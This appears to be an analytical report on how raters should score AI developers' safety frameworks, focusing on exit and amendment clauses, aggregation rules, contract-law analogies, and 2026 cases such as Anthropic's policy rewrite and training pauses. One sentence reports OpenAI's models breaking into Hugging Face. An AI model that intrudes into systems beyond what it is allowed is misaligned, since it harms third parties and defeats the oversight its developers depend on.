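The exit itself can still score 0. If a rater grades each framework by its easiest exit, usually the power to amend, multiplying by the plain exit factor will reduce almost all the scores to 0, so they won't show which framework is better. A floor restores the differences, but, as with addition, an exit score that every developer shares doesn't change their order. Multiplying therefore helps most with exits that vary between developers, such as competitor clauses.

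### Where the scale starts

Multiplication also requires numbers on a ratio scale, like lengths, where 0 means that nothing is left and 0.8 is twice as much as 0.4. The scores raters give to text are usually closer to an ordinal scale, which shows only that one clause is stricter than another. In SaferAI's scheme, 50% is better than 25%, but not necessarily twice as good.

How much multiplication matters can depend on where zero is set. In Mazziotta and Pareto's data on Italian regions, every score is far from 0, so the penalty for uneven scores almost disappears. Valle d'Aosta does badly on life expectancy, but its geometric mean is only 0.2 below its arithmetic mean. In the Human Development Index, Zimbabwe's income was so close to the minimum that the penalty was very large. If the minimum were $100 instead of $163, the invented country's extra year of life would be worth $4.23 instead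 of $0.71.

A rater of exit clauses could run into this problem without noticing. Suppose one coder marks exits from 0 to 4, another marks them from 1 to 5, and each divides by the top mark. Even if they agree completely about the clauses, an unrestricted exit gets 0 from the first coder and 0.2 from the second, who has in effect introduced a floor. If they score everything else the same, the first coder puts B ahead of C, 0.36 to 0.32, and the second puts C ahead of B, 0.42 to 0.41.

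The additive rule would not have this difficulty, since adding a constant to everyone's score on one component leaves the order unchanged. But if a rater stretches the scale of one component, say by marking exits out of 2 instead of 1, that component gains weight and the ranking may change. Stretching does not affect the ranking under the geometric mean or the plain exit factor. Multiplying therefore requires a true zero, while adding requires a common unit, so that 0.1 for a better threshold is worth as much as 0.1 for a tighter exit.

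For exit clauses, a true zero is arguably easier to find than a common unit, because an unrestricted exit has none of the five restrictions on the checklist. There is no similar basis for deciding how much notice is worth as much as an exact threshold. The marks between 0 and 1 still depend on judgment under both rules, and Caperna warns that either kind of average needs quantitative indicators. One more half-mark for C's exit would raise its score from 0.4 to 0.5 and put C ahead of B under the plain exit factor, 0.40 to 0.36.

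A rater who multiplies can at least show how much these choices matter by publishing the floors at which neighbouring commitments swap ranks. B and C swap at 0.17, so their order is fragile. A doesn't pass B until the floor reaches about 0.57, so a reader would have to believe that a freely revocable promise keeps more than half its value to rank A higher.

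## The case for reporting the exit clause apart from the score

Whether B or C ranks higher depends on how much value a promise keeps when the developer can drop it. A rater can leave that judgment to the reader. On this view, the precision of a promise and the ease of revoking it are separate properties, like the salary and the notice period in a job offer. An employer states both without multiplying them together, because an applicant with savings will care less about the notice period than one with a mortgage.

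Readers of safety frameworks also have different needs. An official drafting a safety standard wants to know which developer has written the best thresholds and safeguards. If the official copies them into law, the developer's own exit clause stops mattering, so a score that marks Commitment A down to almost nothing is useless for this purpose. An employee deciding whether to rely on a promised pause will look at the exit clause first, and may be misled by a score of 0.65.

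A two-part label is the simplest way to serve both. The rater averages every component except the exit and describes the exit next to the result. Commitment A's label would be "0.87 for content, unrestricted exit".

| Commitment | Content | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | Unrestricted |
| B | 0.60 | Restricted (0.6) |
| C | 0.80 | Partly restricted (0.4) |
| D | 1.00 | Unrestricted |
| E | 0 | No exit clause |
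| F | 0.60 | Tightly restricted (0.9) |

The rater still needs a formula to score the content, but does not combine that score with the exit. A reader can then rank two commitments without weighing content against exit only if one is at least as good in both columns and better in one. Only two of the 15 pairs meet this condition, with D beating A and F beating B. The ranking of the other 13 depends on how much the reader cares about the exit.

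The two properties are also harder to separate than the label suggests. "We may consider" lowers the score for firmness of wording, which is part of the content, but it also leaves the developer as free as an exit clause would, so a rater has to decide which column such phrases belong in and count them only once. E's label, "no exit clause", sounds like praise even though E doesn't commit the developer to anything.

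### GovAI's seven grades

The rubric that Alaga and colleagues wrote at GovAI in 2024 has even more separate grades. Graders give each of its seven criteria, which are divided into three groups, a letter from A (gold standard) to F (substandard).

- **Effectiveness:** whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. The criteria are credibility and robustness.
- **Adherence:** whether the company is likely to follow it. The criteria are feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which means that the staff in charge have enough resources and independence.
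- **Assurance:** whether outsiders can verify the first two. The criteria are transparency and external scrutiny.

The seven criteria have 21 indicators between them, which are questions that help the grader choose a letter. Alaga and colleagues recommend against a single overall grade because they think it would lose important nuances and doubt that the criteria matter equally. They say a framework that got an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on everything else would not be praiseworthy.

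None of the 21 indicators is about waivers or other exit clauses, so a grader has to decide where to count them. Credibility is the natural place. If a framework lets a company drop its safeguards and release a dangerous model, then following the framework does not keep risk acceptable. But the same clause could improve other grades. Feasibility includes how hard the commitments are to meet, and a commitment that the company can exit at will is very easy to meet. Compliance is about how likely the company is to keep to the framework, and a company that uses an exit written into the text hasn't departed from it. Robustness includes whether the company keeps revising the framework, which an amendment power allows it to do.

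One exit clause could therefore lower one grade and raise three, and a reader could not tell this from the seven letter grades. This is a good reason to grade exits separately. The rubric would need little change, since Alaga and colleagues already want independent experts to review a framework whenever the company updates it. Their proposed methods for applying the rubric would also help. If a panel of experts graded the exit, the rater could publish the spread of their grades along with the average, so readers could see how much the experts disagreed. An auditor with access to confidential records could also check whether the company had ever used its waiver, which nobody can learn from the framework's text.

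### METR's side-by-side comparison

METR compares safety frameworks without grading them. It identifies nine common elements, lists the companies whose frameworks contain each one, and quotes the companies' wording side by side. It also quotes the matching passages of California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Halting deployment, halting development and updating the policy are three separate elements, so a reader can look up a company's promise to stop and its power to change that promise without a score combining the two.

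The quotations show differences that a list of company names does not. METR counts both Meta and xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds. In the quoted passages, Meta writes that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". These are very different commitments, but readers have to read the quotations to see that, and the texts were scored to reduce the amount of reading.

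### Ranking without a merged score

Raters who need a ranking, for example to tell a customer which of three developers has made the strongest commitment, can compare the commitments in pairs without merging the components. Munda and Nardo proposed this for country indices in *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries*. The idea comes from voting theory, in particular the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on elections. Each component counts as a voter, with its weight as its number of votes.

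For each pair of commitments a and b, the rater adds up the weights of the components on which a scores higher. If a and b tie on a component, each gets half its weight:

s(a, b) = (weights where a > b) + ½ (weights where a = b).

The two totals for a pair, s(a, b) and s(b, a), add up to 1. For every possible ranking of the commitments, the rater then adds up s(a, b) over all pairs in which the ranking puts a above b, and chooses the ranking with the highest sum.

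The method uses only the order of the scores, so letter grades are enough. It doesn't need the true zero that multiplication requires or the common unit that addition requires. Alaga and colleagues illustrate their rubric with grades for five invented frameworks. The second and third are each ahead on three criteria and tie on the seventh, so they tie overall in a pairwise comparison with equal weights. If a reader instead turns the letters into numbers, with 5 for an A and 0 for an F, the second framework averages 1.71 and the third 1.57, because the second is ahead by two letters on one criterion. That result depends on the assumption that the same step, say from E to D, is worth as much on one criterion as on another.

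With equal weights, the comparisons between A, B and C come out like this:

| Pair | Who is ahead on what | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A on threshold, wording and verification; B on exit | 0.75 to 0.25 |
| C against B | C on threshold, wording and verification; B on exit | 0.75 to 0.25 |
| A against C | Tie on threshold; A on wording and verification; C on exit | 0.625 to 0.375 |

The order A, C, B has the most support, with 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.625 = 2.125 out of a possible 3. The runner-up is C, A, B with 1.875. A, the promise its author can drop at will, therefore comes first, which it did not do even under the additive rule. It ranks above C despite leading by only 0.1 on wording and 0.1 on verification and trailing by 0.4 on the exit, because the sizes of the leads don't count.

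A rater may reasonably object that 0.1 is too small a difference to count as a vote. *Choosing Aggregation Rules for Composite Indicators* (Munda, 2011) describes a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie. If the rater treats differences of 0.1 or less as ties, C beats A by 0.625 to 0.375 and takes first place. A still beats B by 0.75 to 0.25.

Changing the weights doesn't help B much either. B beats A only if the exit has more than half the total weight, compared with about 0.31 under addition. In *Step 6*, a set of European Commission training slides on this method, Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019) rule out any weight of 50% or more, so no weight they allow can put B above A. Their limit makes sense, because a component with more than half the weight would decide every pair in which it wasn't tied.

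This is an odd result for a method that its supporters call non-compensatory, but they use the word in a narrower sense. Munda defines compensation as offsetting a disadvantage on one indicator with a sufficiently large advantage on another. Pairwise ranking never allows that, because a large advantage counts the same as a small one. The weights therefore measure how important each indicator is, not how much of one indicator makes up for a loss on another. But a commitment with three small advantages can still rank above another despite one enormous disadvantage, such as an unrestricted exit.

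A rater who wants the exit clause to be decisive has to add a veto. One way, borrowed from ELECTRE, is to cancel a commitment's support in any pair where its exit score is more than 0.3 below the other commitment's. A then has no support against B or C, and the ranking with the most support becomes C, B, A. Because the veto produces this order, the rater must defend the veto with the same arguments as any other.

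Pairwise comparison can also produce a cycle. Munda gives Condorcet's example, with 60 voters and three options. Option a beats b by 33 votes to 27, b beats c by 42 to 18, and c beats a by 35 to 25, so every option loses to another. Choosing the ranking with the most support resolves the cycle and gives b, then c, then a. A developer in a's position would be annoyed to come last after beating the winner head to head. The method is also harder to check than a sum. Twelve frameworks have 479,001,600 possible rankings, which a computer can easily handle but a reader can't check by hand.

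### Readers make their own totals

If a rater publishes separate grades and no total, somebody else will probably work one out. Alaga and colleagues expect that readers might do so intuitively, giving every criterion the same weight. In their invented example, the fifth framework gets an A for transparency but a D for credibility. Its seven grades average exactly a C, from which a reader would learn little about the doubt over whether the framework would work at all. An average could hide an exit clause in the same way. If exits were an eighth criterion, a framework with an F for exits and As for everything else would average 4.4, between a B and an A.

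For this reason Alaga and colleagues think it may be important to give readers a way of turning the separate grades into an overall one. Their tentative suggestion is to multiply the three groups:

(w₁ × Effectiveness) × (w₂ × Adherence) × (w₃ × Assurance).

Multiplying the weighted group scores penalises a low score in any group, as intended. But the weights have no effect on the ranking, because they multiply every framework's total by the same number, w₁w₂w₃. To make effectiveness count for more, a rater would have to use the weights as exponents, as in the weighted geometric mean.

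METR's comparison is just as easy to turn into a league table. Anyone who counts the elements in each framework will find Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft tied at nine out of nine, with Cohere last at four. In the SaferAI study, five of those six scored from 20% to 34%. The count also gives updating the policy the same one point as a commitment to halt development, so a company would gain a point for its power to rewrite its promises. METR does not suggest using its table this way, but a journalist could.

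The history of other indices suggests that a single number attracts attention that separate figures do not. The economist Amartya Sen was a leading critic of combining such figures until he saw the attention and debate that the Human Development Index produced. He said that it would not have had the same success without a combined score. Policymakers have also designed university policies around the Shanghai Ranking, despite heavy criticism of its method. Neither case shows whether readers would ignore a warning printed next to a score, so that fear is only a plausible guess. But both suggest that a rater who publishes no total loses some influence over developers, and may leave the ranking to someone who has thought about it less.

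A rater can at least make the warning hard to leave out by putting it in the same cell as the score, as in "0.87, revocable at will". It is then more likely to be copied with the score than if it were in a footnote or a separate column. The rater could also list commitments with unrestricted exits in a table of their own. But if that table appears below the main one as an inferior class, the rater has applied a veto without saying so. Two tables of equal standing, each in alphabetical order, would avoid this.

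The warning also has to distinguish one developer from another. "The company may change this policy" would appear next to almost every name, so readers would have little reason to notice it. A label describing the specific exit clause is more useful. For OpenAI's competitor clause, it might read "may relax safeguards if a rival's are weaker; must announce it; chief executive decides".

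## Does an unrestricted exit empty the commitment?

A label such as "revocable at will" helps readers only if they know how much to mark such a promise down. The other rules need the same information. A veto to zero is right only if a freely revocable promise is worth nothing, a plain average is right only if the promise loses just its marks for the exit, and the exit factor needs a value for its floor. Judges and economists have dealt with promises of this kind, and AI developers supplied some evidence in 2026.

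### Illusory promises in contract law

American lawyers call a promise illusory if the person who made it is free not to perform. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, defines a promise in section 2 as a statement of intention that justifies the other party in thinking the speaker is committed. According to its official commentary, words that leave performance entirely to the speaker's choice are not a promise. Suppose a merchant writes, "I will deliver 100 tonnes of coal in May unless I change my mind." The buyer has learned something about the merchant's plans but has no legal claim if the coal never arrives.

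Section 77 covers people who promise to do one of several things and keep the choice for themselves. Their promise counts as consideration, the thing of value that each side of a contract must give, if every option would have been worth something to the other party, or if outside events may well remove the worthless option before the choice is due. Commitment A, the strong promise with an unrestricted exit, fails both tests because the developer can install the safeguards or drop the commitment. If the developer had to install the safeguards or pay a million dollars to a university laboratory that had bargained for the promise, both options would be worth something to the laboratory. A court would then probably find a real promise, even though the developer could still release the model unprotected. A competitor clause might pass the second test, since the developer doesn't control whether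 a rival releases a model carelessly.

Contract law works much like a veto with a very low threshold. A promise with no restriction on exit fails, but almost any genuine restriction saves it, because courts rarely ask whether the restriction is strict enough.

Judges will also read an obligation into a contract to save it. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer had given Otis Wood the exclusive right to sell her endorsements in return for half the profits. She then endorsed goods without him and kept the money. When he sued, she argued that he had never promised to do anything, so there was no contract for her to break. Judge Benjamin Cardozo found an unwritten promise by Wood to make reasonable efforts, because otherwise Wood could have held the exclusive right, done nothing with it and left her with no income from it. A sympathetic judge might similarly expect an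 AI developer to use its exit clause in good faith. But Wood's contract did not mention his efforts, and a judge would find it much harder to infer a duty from a text that expressly lets the developer leave for any reason.

The amendment power has a closer parallel in American employment, where some employers require staff to arbitrate disputes under rules that the employer may rewrite. In 1997 Halliburton told its employees that anyone who stayed on after the new year accepted such a scheme. An employee it later demoted argued that the company's promise to arbitrate was illusory, but the Texas Supreme Court disagreed in *In re Halliburton* (2002), because Halliburton could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about, and could end the scheme only after ten days' notice and only for disputes that had not yet arisen.

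A federal appeals court applied the same Texas law in *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* (2012) and reached the opposite result. The gym chain had promised employees written notice of changes, but it could still apply a change to an existing dispute. It could have waited for a claim before deciding whether to arbitrate. The court held that its promise to arbitrate was illusory despite the notice requirement.

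An AI developer could meet the *Halliburton* standard by promising that no amendment would apply to a model that had already reached a threshold. Neither Anthropic's amendment power nor OpenAI's has that limit. Such a limit would have prevented Anthropic's last-minute narrowing of a security standard in May 2025. The checklist for exits does not account for this, since it gives a full mark for a fixed notice period even if the developer can wait out the period and then apply the weaker rule to a finished model.

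A safety framework is not usually a contract. The developer publishes it publicly, nobody gives anything in return, and an outsider would have trouble suing if the developer broke it. Contract law therefore can't establish what a framework is worth. It does support part of the case for a veto, because courts treat a completely unrestricted exit as different in kind from a restricted one. But courts are deciding whether to enforce a promise, and people keep many promises that no court would enforce.

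### The cost of leaving

Economists start from the penalty for breaking the promise. Susanne Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied a government that puts a strict central banker in charge of inflation but can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. Without a penalty, the government overrules the banker whenever inflation is convenient, and the appointment achieves nothing. If overruling is impossible, the banker may stick to a policy that is disastrous in a crisis. The best penalty is therefore above zero but finite.

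A stripped-down version of her model fits safety frameworks. Let g be what the developer gains by leaving a commitment on a particular occasion, and c what leaving costs it. The developer keeps its promise if g is no larger than c. If F is the cumulative distribution of g, which gives the chance that the gain is at or below any given amount, then

P(the developer keeps its promise) = P(g ≤ c) = F(c).

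With c = 0, the developer complies only when leaving would gain it nothing, as it would have without a promise. This is the pure discretion that supporters of a veto have in mind. However, an exit clause that sets no penalty doesn't make c zero, because employees may resign, customers may lose confidence and regulators may take an interest.

The numbers below are invented. In the middle column, the gain from leaving is equally likely to fall anywhere between a loss of $20 million and a profit of $80 million. In the last column, the top of the range is $780 million.

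| Situation | Cost of leaving | Chance of compliance, ordinary stakes | Chance of compliance, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | $0 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Promise with an unrestricted exit; staff and customers object | $10 million | 30% | 3.75% |
| Promise with no exit; leaving is an open breach | $40 million | 60% | 7.5% |

At ordinary stakes, the promise with the free exit raises the chance of compliance by 10 points, and the promise with no exit raises it by 40. The free exit therefore leaves a quarter of the promise's effect. This gives the floor of the exit factor a meaning that a rater could try to estimate:

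f = [F(c₀) − F(0)] / [F(c₁) − F(0)],

where c₀ is the cost of leaving through an unrestricted exit and c₁ is the cost when there is no exit clause. Here f = 0.25. It is also 0.25 at high stakes, but there even the promise with no exit is kept only about one time in thirteen. Removing an exit clause does little for a promise that is very expensive to keep.

The law may add less to c than it appears to, because Anthropic and OpenAI both comply with California's SB 53 through documents separate from their own safety frameworks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If a developer abandons one of those extra practices, the main penalty is likely to be embarrassment.

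A developer that waives a safeguard in private avoids embarrassment and loses no customers over it unless somebody leaks the decision. A revocable promise is worth something only if revoking it harms the developer, and much of that harm comes from having to give notice and publish reasons. But an exit clause can also reduce the harm by giving the developer a better defence than admitting it broke its word. It can say, for example, that it used a provision it published two years ago.

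Some researchers think agreements can be better with exits than without them. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modelled governments that promise to keep tariffs low without knowing what pressure their industries will put on them later. A government with no legal way out may break the agreement altogether when the pressure peaks. With an escape clause, it can raise a tariff for a while, accept a penalty and return to its commitment. Agreements with such clauses are easier to reach and last longer, but only if using the clause carries a penalty. Otherwise, governments would use it all the time.

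Indices of fiscal rules, the limits countries set on their own deficits and debts, follow similar reasoning. *Fiscal Rules in Response to the Crisis* (Schaechter, Kinda and colleagues, 2012), an International Monetary Fund paper that introduced one such index, treats a well-defined escape clause as a strength. Such a clause should name a small set of triggering events, say who decides whether one has occurred and specify how the government returns to the rule. The European Commission's index also gives credit for clearly defined escape clauses. Under a separate heading, it gives the most marks to rules whose targets the government cannot adjust and the fewest to rules whose targets the government can set freely. A country can thus gain points for a waiver with strict conditions and lose points for a power to amend the target.

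The trade and fiscal evidence challenges the checklist, which gives its highest score to a commitment with no exit. A commitment with a costly exit and fixed terms for restoring the commitment might deserve at least as high a score. The checklist also has no row for those terms, although losing a safeguard for six weeks is less serious than losing it permanently. None of this supports an unrestricted exit, because its author has not made leaving costly.

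### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the framework that scored highest in SaferAI's study, lasted just over nine months. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which left out the pledge to pause. Anthropic used its power to amend the policy, which had fewer conditions, instead of invoking the old text's competitor clause. Raters can cite this case if they worry that a developer with several exits will take the easiest one.

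Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives three main reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. In biology, for instance, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such trials finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Third, the safeguards for the next levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

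Anthropic also considered defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. It deserves some credit for that, because diluted definitions would have been much harder for raters to detect than a dropped pledge. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a blunter explanation in a TIME interview that Futurism quoted. He said that stopping training wouldn't help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

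Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later worked on Anthropic's rewrite, has made the most detailed defence of it. He says that a voluntary pause was never a central goal. The policies were supposed to make companies work urgently on safeguards and to test practices that governments could later require, and neither aim needed an unbreakable promise. It was enough that a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had set itself. In the model's terms, he was relying on a positive but modest cost of leaving.

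His other argument is that the original policy would have made it harder to assess risk honestly. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without something like a pause of several years. Staff who assessed risk would therefore have been under constant pressure to conclude that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. A heavier penalty for leaving might make this worse, since a developer that could not bear the consequences of admitting that a promise is due would have a strong motive to conclude that the promise is not due. Karnofsky concedes that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment.

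Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had technically reserved the right to change its policy, but regards the change as the end of an experiment in self-government. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also argues that if, by Anthropic's own account, soft commitments that were damaging to break had produced better safeguards, Anthropic was giving up something that worked. In a second article on the new version, he adds that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Anthropic still recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, so he asks why the leading company should not at least adopt the measures it thinks everyone needs.

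The critics are right about the pledge to pause. If Karnofsky's forecast was sound, Anthropic dropped the pledge because keeping it was about to require a large sacrifice, which is when a binding promise is supposed to hold. Semafor reported that a board member defended the new approach as better than "tying" the company to the mast. That is a reasonable way to run a company in a race, but a rater who had scored the old text as a restraint on Anthropic would have been wrong about the case that mattered most.

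The policy's cheaper promises have a different history. Anthropic had the same power to amend the policy in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons. It says the policy led it to develop the classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, and that it could run the safeguards at reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. He also describes colleagues who objected to weakening a safeguard because Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report. Anthropic and Karnofsky both have an interest in the answer, but their accounts describe a plausible way for a revocable promise to change what a company does.

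Using the exit did have some consequences for Anthropic. Eight months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still defending the rewrite as providing necessary flexibility, in a long reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted. But there was no obvious commercial penalty. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of public trading in November, then settled at around $1.3 trillion.

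OpenAI had done the same the year before, when it added its competitor clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the same rewrite let OpenAI release high-risk models with suitable precautions, although it had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk".

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had reached one of its thresholds. This was probably the basis for the Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Techkoll, which relayed that report, adds that CASRAI, a research administration body, noticed that Anthropic had changed "may imminently meet" to "has met" in its filing for a stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes the amended filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic said that it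 had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not claim that any current model had met the threshold.

The threshold is for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and outsiders had reached mixed conclusions about it. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed an unredacted version of that assessment, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought the company might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. In a longer investigation published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*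 Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold already looked crossed.

The dispute over a few hundredths shows how much room for judgment a numerical threshold leaves. It also partly supports Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, before it had conclusive measurements and nine days before its shares began trading. It might have waited longer if the declaration had obliged it to stop.

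Under the current policy, the consequences are much milder. Zinner lists plans to record all critical AI development, look for security threats from people and AI systems, improve alignment tests and publish findings for external review. Under version 2.2, a comparable finding would have required Anthropic to have stronger safeguards in place or stop, unless it used its competitor clause. Anthropic amended that promise in February, before the November event that would have tested it.

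Anthropic restructured the policy openly, with reasons, and before it had declared the threshold met, so the closer comparison in contract law looks to be Halliburton's prospective amendments rather than the gym chain's. But Anthropic could foresee that the threshold would be met. Halliburton was barred from changing the rules only for disputes it knew about, and forecasting a threshold is not quite the same as knowing about a dispute.

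### Restraint without an obligation

The pauses of late 2026 suggest that developers with an unrestricted exit don't always take the profitable course. But each pause is evidence about frameworks only if a framework contributed to it.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI did not place Astra at that level until September, so the requirement did not formally apply yet, but it was close enough to applying to be a plausible reason for the pause.

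Anthropic's measures came at the end of November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks so that it had time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and it paused the general release of new frontier models.

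| Action in 2026 | Did the developer's own framework require it? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | Not yet, but it would have required safeguards in development once Astra was rated Critical |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research | No; Anthropic calls it an experiment |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Possibly in part, if the missing safeguards concerned chemical or biological weapons |

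The six-week delay is the clearest case. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic could hardly claim the secure lead that would have obliged it to delay. He also did not claim that its rivals had catastrophic risk under control, which was the other condition for a promised delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the measures as voluntary and unilateral.

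How significant the delay was is disputed. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" in such a close race. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Anthropic would also extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which would make up for part of the lost time.

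Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. It also notes that Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds had to buy the stock that day. The post still accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had disclosed one in its October filing and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That risk therefore made a voluntary pause more credible than the safety framework could.

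Anthropic may have sacrificed more in an earlier case. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. He thought the company had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

All this shows that companies sometimes hold back when no text obliges them to, because their leaders are worried, their staff would object or their investors would sue. It does not prove the broader claim, which supporters of adding points might make, that a free exit doesn't empty a promise. In the model, these motives raise F(0), the chance of compliance without a promise, and a rater should not credit a framework with that. A revocable promise earns credit only for restraint that would not have happened without it, and the classifiers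 of 2025 are better evidence of such restraint than the delay of 2026.

The pauses weaken the argument for a veto that a developer with a free exit will make no sacrifice for safety, but they do not show that it will do enough. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself.

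### Which exits come close to emptying a promise

The most damaging exits carry no penalty, are private and can be used after the threshold has been crossed. A chief executive who can waive a safeguard for a finished model without telling anyone faces almost no consequences for doing so. OpenAI comes close to this when it considers rivals' weaker protections when deciding that its own are "sufficient", since it need not announce that it has done so. An amendment that takes effect on the day of publication is nearly as bad if the developer can apply it to a model that is ready for release. A floor close to zero seems right in these cases.

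A public amendment made well before any model reaches the threshold leaves more of the promise intact. How much more depends on how hard the promise would be to keep. Anthropic's experience suggests a fairly high floor for safeguards that a company can sustain, such as classifiers, and a very low one for a pledge to pause for years while competitors continue. A single floor for a whole framework would be too low for the first kind of promise and too high for the second.

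These estimates rest on a handful of cases, mostly from one company and described in its own words. A better estimate would need a record of every occasion on which a commitment came due, with the date, the burden of complying and whether the developer complied, waived the commitment or amended it. Even that record would take time to become informative. If a developer had complied on all three of three occasions, and the occasions were independent and alike, the true rate of compliance could still be as low as 37% (the 95% lower bound, 0.05^(1/3)). After ten out of ten, the bound would rise to 74%.

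Anthropic already publishes something similar for its less formal goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each goal it has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an internal system that found ways round its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. But it chooses these goals to be achievable, so meeting them is little evidence of whether it would keep a promise it badly wanted to escape.

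The most useful entries would be proposed exits that the company refused, but those almost never become public. If a product team asked for a waiver and the board said no, outsiders would see only an ordinary launch a few weeks later. Evaluators working inside a developer could record such refusals if they attended the right meetings. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give evaluators access like an employee's, but Mowshowitz reports that the access has so far fallen short of that.

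## What each rule does to published scores and to coding errors

Invented commitments show how the rules differ, but not how much the choice of rule matters for real companies. The scores that Stelling and colleagues published for SaferAI allow a rough test of that. Each company's total is the average of four dimension scores, so anyone can combine those scores using a different rule.

### Twelve companies under three rules

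The table lists the dimension scores in the order risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance. Stelling and colleagues calculated only averages. The geometric means, the minimums and all the recalculated scores in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations from their rounded percentages.

| Company | Dimension scores (%) | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
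|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26, 21, 41, 49 | 34.3 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 32, 28, 38, 35 | 33.3 | 33.0 | 28 |
| G42 | 17, 18, 24, 38 | 24.3 | 23.0 | 17 |
| Meta | 23, 27, 20, 15 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 22, 21, 27, 12 | 20.5 | 19.7 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 7, 13, 28, 25 | 18.3 | 15.9 | 7 |
| Amazon | 11, 16, 23, 21 | 17.8 | 17.1 | 11 |
| xAI | 22, 21, 5, 16 | 16.0 | 13.9 | 5 |
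| NVIDIA | 14, 11, 14, 23 | 15.5 | 14.9 | 11 |
| Magic | 12, 14, 8, 10 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Naver | 7, 7, 8, 18 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7 |
| Cohere | 7, 5, 12, 7 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 5 |

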